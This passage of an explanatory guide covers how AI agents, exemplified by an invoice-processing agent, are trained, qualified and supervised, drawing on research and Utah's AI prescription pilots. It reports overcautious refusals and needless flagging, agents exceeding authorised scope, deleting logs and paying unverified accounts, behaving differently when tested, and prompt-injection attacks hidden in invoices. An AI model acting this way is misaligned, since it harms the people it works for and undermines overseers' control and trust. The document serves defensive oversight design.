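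Worked cases then show how the rules apply. Each contains an invoice, the relevant records, the correct action and the reason for it. They should include pairs that look alike but need different treatment, such as a second delivery under one purchase order and a second bill for the same delivery. A long run of approvals may lead the AI to approve something it should refuse. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), a small model correctly released two email addresses and then released a third that it should have withheld. It refused the same request when the two earlier questions were about room numbers instead. The effect may be weaker for written examples given to a larger model, because those precedents were the model's own actions and the study concerned models small enough to run on a personal device. Still, including some refusals among the worked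 cases takes almost no effort.

After that, the agent practises in a simulated accounts system with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank. A clerk would learn from working through 500 invoices, but the agent's weights don't change, and unless it stores notes, the next copy starts with no record of the exercise. The people running the exercise learn where the agent goes wrong, rewrite the instructions and try again. They should run each case several times to check reliability, and keep some cases back for the later tests of readiness.

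Some of the practice invoices should be misleading by accident, such as a bill that a supplier has sent again under a new number or a credit note that looks like an invoice. Others should contain deliberate attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. For the invoice agent, this might be a line of small print telling it to treat the supplier's new bank account as verified. The Centre also describes a more ordinary case, in which someone asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A supplier's polite request to correct an address and "clear the old queries" would test the invoice agent for the same weakness.

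The agent also needs practice in refusing, escalating and stopping. An exercise might have a supplier complain three times about a late payment, to see whether the agent still waits for the delivery record. When the agent escalates a case, it should send the supervisor the invoice, the discrepancy and the action it proposes. The exercise should count unnecessary escalations as well as missed ones, because the supervisor is the only person who can answer them and has time for at most 120 cases a day, or 6 per cent of the agent's invoices. To practise stopping, the supervisor interrupts a copy of the agent halfway through an entry and checks that it leaves the record in a clear state. This exercise cannot replace an emergency stop, which must work even if the agent ignores the instruction to stop.

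The last part of the programme lasts as long as the agent has the job. Whenever the supervisor corrects a mistake, someone records the case, the wrong action, the right action, the probable cause and any change made in response. The owner then reruns the old practice cases, because instructions that fix one task can make the agent worse at another. In *SkillsBench*, agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when given skills, often because the skill prescribed an unnecessarily complex method and included no guidance on when to use a simpler one.

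### Learning on the job

A common complaint about AI agents is that they cannot learn on the job as people do, which is true of agents with fixed weights and no memory. Tablan and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves a difficult request today but starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow. They tested how far a memory could make up for this.

In one experiment, AI agents handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, four times each. They had to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules. After each conversation, some agents were told only whether they had succeeded, while others were also given the correct sequence of actions if they had failed. Both groups wrote short rules into a memory for later use. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without memory, 10.3 per cent when told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 per cent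 when also given corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections.

These gains are real, but they come from repeating the same tasks. On their first attempts at later tasks, agents did about as well as they did without memory, even though their memory already held lessons from many earlier tasks. A bank clerk who had worked through 90 cases would presumably find the next one easier. Tablan and colleagues think the tasks may have had little in common. They also supplied feedback that was always correct, which no supervisor can guarantee, and ran each condition only once. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

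Recurring situations make up much of an accounts department's work. If one supplier always bills pallets separately, a note of this will be useful every month. A memory can also remain useful after a change of model. Mistral Large did better with the rules Sonnet had accumulated, at 28.9 per cent, than with its own.

Longer experiments are more worrying. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly rewrite their experience into general lessons. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had it update its lessons after each one, with the correct solutions available throughout. After ten rounds, it solved only a little over half of them. When it drew its lessons from the whole set at once instead, it still solved them all.

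Rewriting caused the damage because each revision dropped useful details or turned a narrow lesson into a broad one, and the next revision built on the result. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction: an existing error influences the agent's work, and the agent then writes that influence into a new lesson. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, four models managed their own memory over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 per cent and fell back to 48, still above its score without memory, whereas GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 and then fell to 68.

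These results fit with those of Tablan and colleagues, because four attempts at each task would capture the early improvement but might end before any decline. Their system also stored narrow rules for specific situations and instructed agents not to weaken a rule that someone had verified. For the invoice agent, it would be sensible to keep the original record of each corrected case and rarely rewrite the general lessons.

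*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests learning over a series of related assignments. Its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, each have five levels, and an agent must pass one level before trying the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Across 17 systems, diagnostic feedback and a second attempt added a median of 5.3 points. These results are weaker evidence about learning than the benchmark's name suggests, since an agent may fail a level because the work is hard, and the headline results do not compare the same agents with and without memory.

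Deployed agents can accumulate facts, exceptions and corrected procedures, so the complaint is too strong if it means that they never improve. They even have one advantage over people, because once the owner updates the shared instructions, all ten copies have the new rule for their next invoice without a training session. But notes have not been shown to provide the growth in general competence that an employer expects from a clerk after a year. The failures that Khatri examined came from a lack of skill, which a file of facts did not supply.

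### How a bad lesson reaches every copy

A memory can also make an agent more dangerous even when it is accurate and no attacker is involved. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded such notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, where a simple check or a question to the user would have revealed a problem.

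Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action less than 1 per cent of the time without memory, but with the notes Sonnet took it 66 to 81 per cent of the time and Opus 35 to 58 per cent. In one example similar to the invoice agent's work, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The results show that one casual remark can lead an agent to act unsafely in later tasks. They do not predict how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers designed these tasks so that the old permission would not apply.

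A model-assisted comparison rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than the user's original instruction. Keeping the full conversation instead of a note usually reduced unsafe actions, but they still occurred in 10 to 60 per cent of cases. It did not help Sonnet 4.6 when the agent had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions that contained one harmful item. The rate of unsafe actions was then about 83 per cent with either kind of memory. This is a concern for anyone who approves payments in batches.

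Suppose the supervisor tells one copy of the invoice agent not to ask about some small price differences on stationery orders, and the copy writes, "Supervisor does not want questions about price differences." A clerk would probably understand that the remark was about stationery. If the note stays in that copy's memory, it affects only that copy's work, but if all ten copies share a memory, it can affect 250 invoices in the first hour.

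Demands for more care can backfire in the same way. Liang and colleagues also tested notes from conversations in which users complained that earlier feedback had let errors through. With those notes, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. An invoice agent that took a similar lesson from one angry email about an overpayment might start querying hundreds of correct invoices.

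Agents can also learn bad lessons from past success. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents could underestimate the risk of a behaviour when their memories contained only its good outcomes. If the invoice agent's memory held five cases where it paid before the delivery record arrived and the goods still came, early payment would look like normal practice.

The owner can reduce these risks by letting copies propose lessons but not share them. A person would approve each lesson after adding its source, the cases it covers and an expiry date. The approver should test the note as well as read it, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's apparent breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it did. This means loading the note into a single copy in the simulated system and trying cases just outside its intended scope. If a bad lesson still gets through, someone has to delete it, look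 for later notes based on it, and review the invoices the copies handled while it was in force.

### Why knowing a rule is not enough

If someone asks the trained invoice agent whether it may pay an invoice into an unverified account, it will say no. That answer shows that the rule is in its input and that the model can reproduce it. The answer is poor evidence of what the agent will do at the end of a long case, when it also has a persuasive email from the supplier and a note in memory about not bothering the supervisor.

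The model processes an instruction as text, along with the invoice, the email and everything else in its input. The instruction makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, and the effect is often large. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used a programming tool 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. But an instruction alone cannot prevent the model from producing an output it forbids. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, and may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them.

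A model can also misapply a rule it has been given. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that putting a decision rule into the prompt did not reliably make three models follow it. For one of them, Anthropic's Haiku, the difficulty seemed to lie in applying the rule, which repeating it in capital letters would not fix.

Small failure rates also add up because the invoice agent handles so many invoices. If a rule applies to every invoice and the agent follows it 99.9 per cent of the time, the ten copies will break it about twice a day. That may be acceptable for a rule about how to word a query to a supplier, but not for one about which bank account receives the money. The accounts system itself should therefore refuse any payment that breaks the bank account rule, whatever the agent has learned.

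## Deciding when an AI worker is ready

Once the invoice agent has finished its practice, the owner has to decide whether it may start work. The owner bases this decision on tests and supervised trial work, together called qualification. A successful demonstration shows only that the agent can process an invoice correctly, but the company needs it to do so 2,000 times a day.

### Capability and reliability

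An agent can be capable of a task but far from reliable at it. If an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would have to succeed on about 99.4 per cent of single runs.

The independence assumption makes a big difference. Suppose a second agent always gets the same five of every 100 invoices wrong and the other 95 right. Its average is also 95 per cent, but the chance that it gets a randomly chosen invoice right eight times in a row is 95 per cent too. This agent is easier to manage, because the owner can find out what the five invoices have in common and send that kind to a clerk. The owner cannot tell the two agents apart with a test that runs each case only once.

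METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes figures that show how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 3 hours for 80 per cent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

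Those tasks mostly involve software, so the figures do not show how well the model would handle invoices. Since processing an invoice takes a person minutes, the model would presumably succeed far more than 80 per cent of the time. It would need to, because an 80 per cent success rate would leave 400 of the day's 2,000 invoices wrong.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the supervisor checks 250 of the agent's invoices and finds no errors. An agent that makes rare mistakes could easily get through 250 invoices without one, so the true error rate may still be above zero. If the agent gets a proportion *p* of invoices wrong, independently each time, the chance that *n* invoices in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual method is to find the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

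(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

If an AI worker makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above that bound, the worker would complete *n* cases without an error less than one time in 20.

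| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day at that rate | Time to check the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 24 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 200 hours |

The real error rate may be well below the bound, but the owner has no evidence of that yet. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take the supervisor 200 hours, or 25 full working days.

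If the agent makes one error in *n* cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the supervisor would need about 4,700 cases to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. A good agent can easily make that one error. If its true rate were 0.05 per cent, half the limit, it would complete 3,000 invoices without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time. The owner should therefore decide before the trial how many errors to allow in how many cases, and should not keep extending the trial until the agent passes.

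The calculation also assumes that the supervisor catches every error. If the supervisor catches only half of them, the bound doubles. The cases must also resemble the agent's future work, and 250 invoices from one supplier with one layout are closer to a single case repeated. Rare kinds of invoice need their own count. If the 250 included only three credit notes and the agent handled all three correctly, its failure rate on credit notes could still be as high as 63 per cent.

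### Five stages of qualification

The owner can collect this evidence in stages, so that the agent's mistakes do little harm while its reliability is unknown. The numbers in this table are for the invoice agent, and another job would need different ones.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for the next step | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Processes cases kept back from its practice, several times each, in the simulated accounts system | No forbidden action on any run, and an agreed pass rate on the rest | Any forbidden action sends it back to training |
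| Parallel running | Receives live invoices and records what it would do, while clerks do the real work | People have examined every disagreement, and the agent's error rate is within the limit | A serious error that the offline tests missed sends it back to them |
| Every output checked | Prepares entries that take effect only when the supervisor approves them | 3,000 clean cases, or no more than one error in 4,700 | Too many errors return it to parallel running |
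| Sampled checks | Enters ordinary invoices itself, while the supervisor checks a random sample of 120 a day | Several months within the limit | Two errors in one day's sample bring back full checking |
| Wider authority | Takes on one more task, such as larger invoices | A separate record for each new task | A failure in the new task removes that task |

Parallel running provides evidence with the least extra work. If clerks are still processing all 2,000 invoices a day, a program can compare their entries with the agent's, and people need to check only the disagreements. However, the comparison will miss any invoice that the clerk and the agent both got wrong in the same way. Parallel running also cannot test how the agent handles the results of its actions. If the agent decides to email a supplier about missing boxes, nobody sends the email, so the agent has no reply to deal with.

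The third stage can test those exchanges, but the supervisor has time for only 120 invoices a day. Clerks must process the other 1,880, so the company cannot count on saving staff time yet.

In the fourth stage, the rule for returning the agent to an earlier stage has to allow for chance. If the agent's error rate is exactly 0.1 per cent, a daily sample of 120 will contain at least one error on about one day in nine. It will contain two or more on only about one day in 150, so two errors in a day's sample are a reasonable signal that something has changed. This threshold applies to ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong cost code. A single attempt to change a supplier's bank details is enough to send the agent back.

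In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies recommended much the same approach, calling it "graduated autonomy". They advise organisations to restrict what an agent can do at first, then increase its access and independence in phases. Organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen the agent's scope and when to take access away after failures.

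The agencies give no error rates or case counts. This is understandable in guidance for every kind of organisation, but it leaves the hardest decision to the owner. They are more specific about reversing a step, recommending protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so the company does not have to wait for a meeting. They also say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent's confidence in its own work is therefore no reason to promote it.

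### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah is running a graduated scheme whose terms and early results are public. An AI system from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions patients already hold. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agreed to suspend enforcement of certain licensing rules for 12 months. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the state announced the service in January 2026.

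A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system checks a database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards, so they can correct a mistake but not prevent it. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

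Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead gives the first threshold as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives it as 250 requests in each group of medicines. This would be a much stricter test than 250 across all drugs. If 250 cases produce no disagreements, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the disagreement rate at 1.2 per cent. If those cases cover all the drugs together, the bound applies only to the overall rate, and there may be hardly any evidence about the less common classes.

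The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. The state set one for a second pilot, in which Legion, a company, renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system that only just passed could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6 per cent, based on the first group's results, or 1.6 per cent, based on the second's.

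#### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a doctor disagreed, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

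The 91 per cent figure is the better measure because second doctors reviewed only the disagreements, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair second review would also have included some of the renewals that the first doctor had approved. Neither figure would have met Legion's 98 per cent, though the two programmes may not count agreement in the same way. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample, and the state has since started an independent review.

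Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of the system's refusals to renew prescriptions and considered the other 31 per cent overly cautious. Nonalgorithmic cites data published in October by the public broadcaster KUER, which reported that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, about a quarter and far below 72 per cent. The two figures may be compatible, because a request can fail before the system makes any recommendation, for example if it cannot verify the prescription.

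About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the cases in which doctors disagreed with its system, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and an outside team that tried to make the system fail had found potential vulnerabilities. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the state did not reduce checking simply because time had passed.

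#### The doctors' objections

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, in which the doctor may adjust the dose or notice a side effect or a new drug interaction. Without one, patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learnt of the agreement only after the system was in use.

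The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, a doctor was still approving every renewal, and the state could modify or cancel the programme if it did not meet safety benchmarks. They also said Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase could begin.

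This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection matters most in the third, when no doctor will see most renewals. The results so far cannot settle that objection, because the reviewing doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal, so the clinician has to work out whether the medicine caused it. If the AI never asks a question that would reveal the rash, a doctor who reads its record may approve the renewal too, and the case will count as agreement between the doctor and the AI.

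A stronger test would have doctors interview some of the patients before seeing the system's decision. An independent medical record would also help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 discusses whether to make access to patients' existing records a condition of the pilot. The invoice agent's supervisor should also open the original invoice and delivery record, because a check of the agent's summary would miss whatever the agent left out.

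According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Utah kept the Doctronic programme but removed two drugs from its list. The state has also given medical reviewers and regulators a larger role in newer pilots. Nolla Health's system prescribes eight acne creams and gels, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then review at least 10 per cent each month. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is better than relying only on the number of patients, because somebody has to look at the evidence and take responsibility for the next step.

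### Why a pass may not last

A test result applies only to the system that was tested and the work the test covered. Both can change after the agent has qualified. The model developer may release a new version, or the software vendor may update the software around it. The work can change even if the agent doesn't. For example, the test cases may no longer represent the job after the company takes on foreign suppliers, a tax rule changes, or a large supplier redesigns its invoices.

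A third problem, which can be present from the start, is that an agent may behave differently during a test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre attributes this partly to designers optimising agents for key tests. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly £1,000 would be easy to recognise as an exercise, and an agent that follows every rule on such invoices may be less careful with real ones. More test cases like this would not reveal the difference, and the rule of three would give far too low a bound on the agent's error rate in real work.

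Parallel running helps because the invoices are real, though the agent may still find clues in its software that its entries have no effect. The agencies also suggest varying the timing of tests and whether other agents are present. If the agent's error rate is much higher on live invoices than on offline cases of similar difficulty, the owner should disregard the offline results until someone explains the gap. The agencies acknowledge that current security evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. This is another reason to limit what a newly qualified agent can do.

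### Changes that require requalification

A new model version should send the agent back to the offline tests and restart the count of clean cases, even if the developer describes the update as minor. OpenAI's reported decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates why. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

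No amount of capability can offset this failure of reliability in a model that will act on other people's systems. A company with an agent on GPT-6 Astra might have assumed from the version number that 6.1 was a routine update and switched every copy of the agent overnight. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but a developer cannot test a new version against each customer's rules. The invoice agent's owner should keep the old version working while the new one runs in parallel, and keep the old version available afterwards in case the company needs to switch back.

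After a change to instructions, shared memory or settings, someone reruns the offline cases, and the count restarts only for the kinds of invoice that the change could affect. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many refusals too cautious. That may well be sensible, but the extra approvals would come from cases that the system used to refuse, so the 91 per cent agreement on its earlier approvals is weak evidence about them.

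When an agent gets a new tool or permission, the supervisor should check every new action it makes possible until those actions have their own track record. A new kind of work, such as invoices in foreign currencies, should go through all five stages, while the agent keeps its existing authority over ordinary invoices. The agencies recommend evaluating agents as their models, tools and access change for the same reason.

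Drift is harder to deal with because it happens without anyone deciding to make a change. The owner can set a trigger for requalification in advance, such as the share of invoices from suppliers who were not in the tests. The owner can also requalify the agent at fixed intervals, much as British employers repeat safety training for their staff.

Adding copies of an agent increases the number of errors, even though the error rate stays the same. At 0.1 per cent, ten copies make about two mistakes a day and a hundred would make about 20, so the owner has to decide again whether that rate is low enough.

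## How people supervise AI workers

An agent that has passed every stage of qualification still makes mistakes, so its supervisor has to find and correct them while it works. The harm a supervisor can prevent depends on when they see an action and how many actions they have time to examine.

### Four forms of supervision

With approval before action, the agent prepares an action and waits for a person to allow it. In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can interrupt it. In a review afterwards, a person examines the finished work and corrects any mistakes. In supervision by exception, the agent works alone except on cases flagged for a person by a rule, another program or the agent itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends human control at several points in a workflow: approval for decisions, monitoring and interruption during a task, and auditing afterwards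 with a way to reverse what the agent did.

| Form | Example for the invoice agent | Work it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The supervisor allows or refuses each new supplier | Irreversible actions, if there are few enough to examine | People stop reading the requests when there are too many |
| Live monitoring | The supervisor watches one copy work through a disputed account | Long tasks whose early steps someone can undo | A person can follow only a few copies, and quick actions finish before anyone reacts |
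| Review afterwards | The supervisor checks entries before the company pays them | Reversible actions | An error can spread before the review |
| Supervision by exception | The supervisor sees only the invoices that a rule has flagged | Large volumes of routine, reversible work | Nobody sees an error that the rules do not cover |

Whether a supervisor can reverse an AI worker's action may depend on the company's timetable. If a company pays its suppliers at five o'clock, the supervisor can correct a wrong entry at four by changing the record, but at six someone has to ask the supplier for the money back. Holding each day's entries until the following afternoon would give the supervisor time to catch errors before they cause losses. Nobody can take back an email that a supplier has read, so reviewing sent emails can only improve later ones.

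Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents its customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can undo a great deal. Even a small share can be too many for one person to check. If the invoice agent took ten actions per invoice, 0.8 per cent would come to 160 approvals a day, and the supervisor has time for only 120 careful checks.

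For riskier work, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice in August 2026 that calls for named responsibility, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. For the invoice agent, software would have to do most of the monitoring, for example by alerting the supervisor when the value of entries for one supplier suddenly rises. Error messages are unlikely to help because, as The Irish Times points out, agents tend to go wrong silently, whereas other software often crashes or displays a warning.

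### Who decides when the agent must ask

The owner should decide which actions need approval and set the accounts software to require it. An agent that misreads an invoice may not detect the error, so it would not request approval. A fraudulent email could also lead it to treat approval as unnecessary. The software would still require approval in both cases.

The agent's own questions are still a useful addition to the escalation rules. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The owner can therefore allow the invoice agent to escalate more cases than the rules require, but never fewer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends that agents by default stop and refer uncertain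 cases to a person.

People can do more than approve an AI worker's actions one at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service with two kinds of human check. In one, the user confirms a proposed action. In the other, the user can first change the action's details or add missing context. The paper also lists other options, such as reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out and marking irreversible actions.

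Some evidence suggests that people take plans more seriously than individual requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions. A plan also contains more to disagree with, so more careful reading may not explain the whole gap. The invoice agent's supervisor might review its plan for settling 40 disputed invoices from one supplier before it writes any emails. Each invoice that did not fit the plan would still need a separate decision.

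### What one supervisor can catch

The supervisor can check 120 of the day's 2,000 invoices, or 6 per cent. Checking them all would take 17 people a full day.

Suppose the agent's error rate has risen to 1 per cent, ten times the limit it met during qualification. It now makes about 20 errors a day. Suppose also that the supervisor notices 90 per cent of the errors in the invoices they check. If they choose those invoices at random, the expected number of errors caught is:

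20 × 0.06 × 0.9 = 1.08

The supervisor catches about one error a day and misses 19. Random checks can show that the error rate has risen, but they leave most errors uncorrected.

Supervision by exception does much better if the company can predict where errors will occur. A program might flag invoices with unusual amounts, new suppliers or more than one delivery. If the flagged 6 per cent contain 75 per cent of the errors, the supervisor catches:

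20 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 13.5

This way, the supervisor catches 13 or 14 errors a day for the same amount of work. The other six or seven get through, five because no rule flagged them and one or two because the supervisor missed them.

These figures assume that the supervisor does nothing else for eight hours. If the agent escalates 40 cases and each takes four minutes to answer, the supervisor has time for only 80 checks. A manager deciding how many agents one person can supervise should therefore count the cases that need a person and the minutes each one takes, which matter much more than the number of copies.

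### When the flagging misses a new kind of error

Now suppose a software update makes the agent apply an old tax rate to ten invoices a day. The program flags none of them, because they come from long-standing suppliers and the amounts before tax match the purchase orders. The supervisor still catches 13 or 14 errors a day, but the agent now makes 30, so the share caught has fallen from about two-thirds to 45 per cent. The supervisor's figures do not show this drop.

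The supervisor can guard against this by checking some invoices at random. With 90 checks on flagged invoices and 30 on a random sample of the other 1,910, the supervisor would catch an average of 10 × 30/1,910 × 0.9, or about 0.14, tax errors a day. The first would turn up after about seven working days on average. The supervisor would also catch only about ten of the ordinary errors a day, assuming they are spread evenly over the flagged invoices.

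Random checks are worth keeping because they can reveal a kind of error that nobody anticipated, even though the supervisor misses three errors a day to find one a week. The copies share the same fault, so once the supervisor finds one wrong tax rate, the company could find the other 70 or so with a simple search of the accounts and add a rule to flag any that follow.

Complaints may reveal some errors sooner. An underpaid supplier will probably write in, but suppliers have less reason to report overpayments. The company can also compare totals, such as the tax it expected to pay in a month and the tax the agent recorded.

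### Review load in software companies

Software development provides the best evidence of what happens when AI systems produce more work than people can check. Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which lets colleagues review it before merging it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

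The company reached the goal after ten months. By then AI systems had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The proportion of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

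A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. The usual signs of trouble were also absent. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One interpretation is that much of the old human review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, because these measures miss hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The study also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its review figures show a trend but don't isolate the cause.

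The results are less clear across a larger set of organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public software projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For the most automated contributors, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent. Heavily automated contributors therefore seem to get less review, though for some of them review was light from the start.

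Reviewers report more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, of whom 77.8 per cent said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects. The increase was moderate or significant according to 57.7 per cent.

An accounts department should expect the same pressure. If the invoice agent's workload doubles to 4,000 invoices and the company keeps one supervisor, the share of invoices checked falls to 3 per cent. Reports on the agent's output would show the growth but not the drop in checking. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which work may go ahead without human review.

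### Fatigue and complacency

The capacity calculation also assumed that the supervisor notices 90 per cent of errors all day. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this could be far too optimistic for some kinds of checking. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Each used Claude Code in a test environment and had to approve or refuse its requests to run commands. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

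Testers refused a dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic was also making the case for a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. But real users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, and a person who has found 50 in a row harmless has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

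Checking an invoice for four minutes is more thorough than glancing at a command, so the supervisor should catch more than 13.6 per cent of errors. At that rate, the supervisor would be expected to catch only about two errors in the flagged invoices, instead of 13.5. The company can't know its supervisor's detection rate without measuring it.

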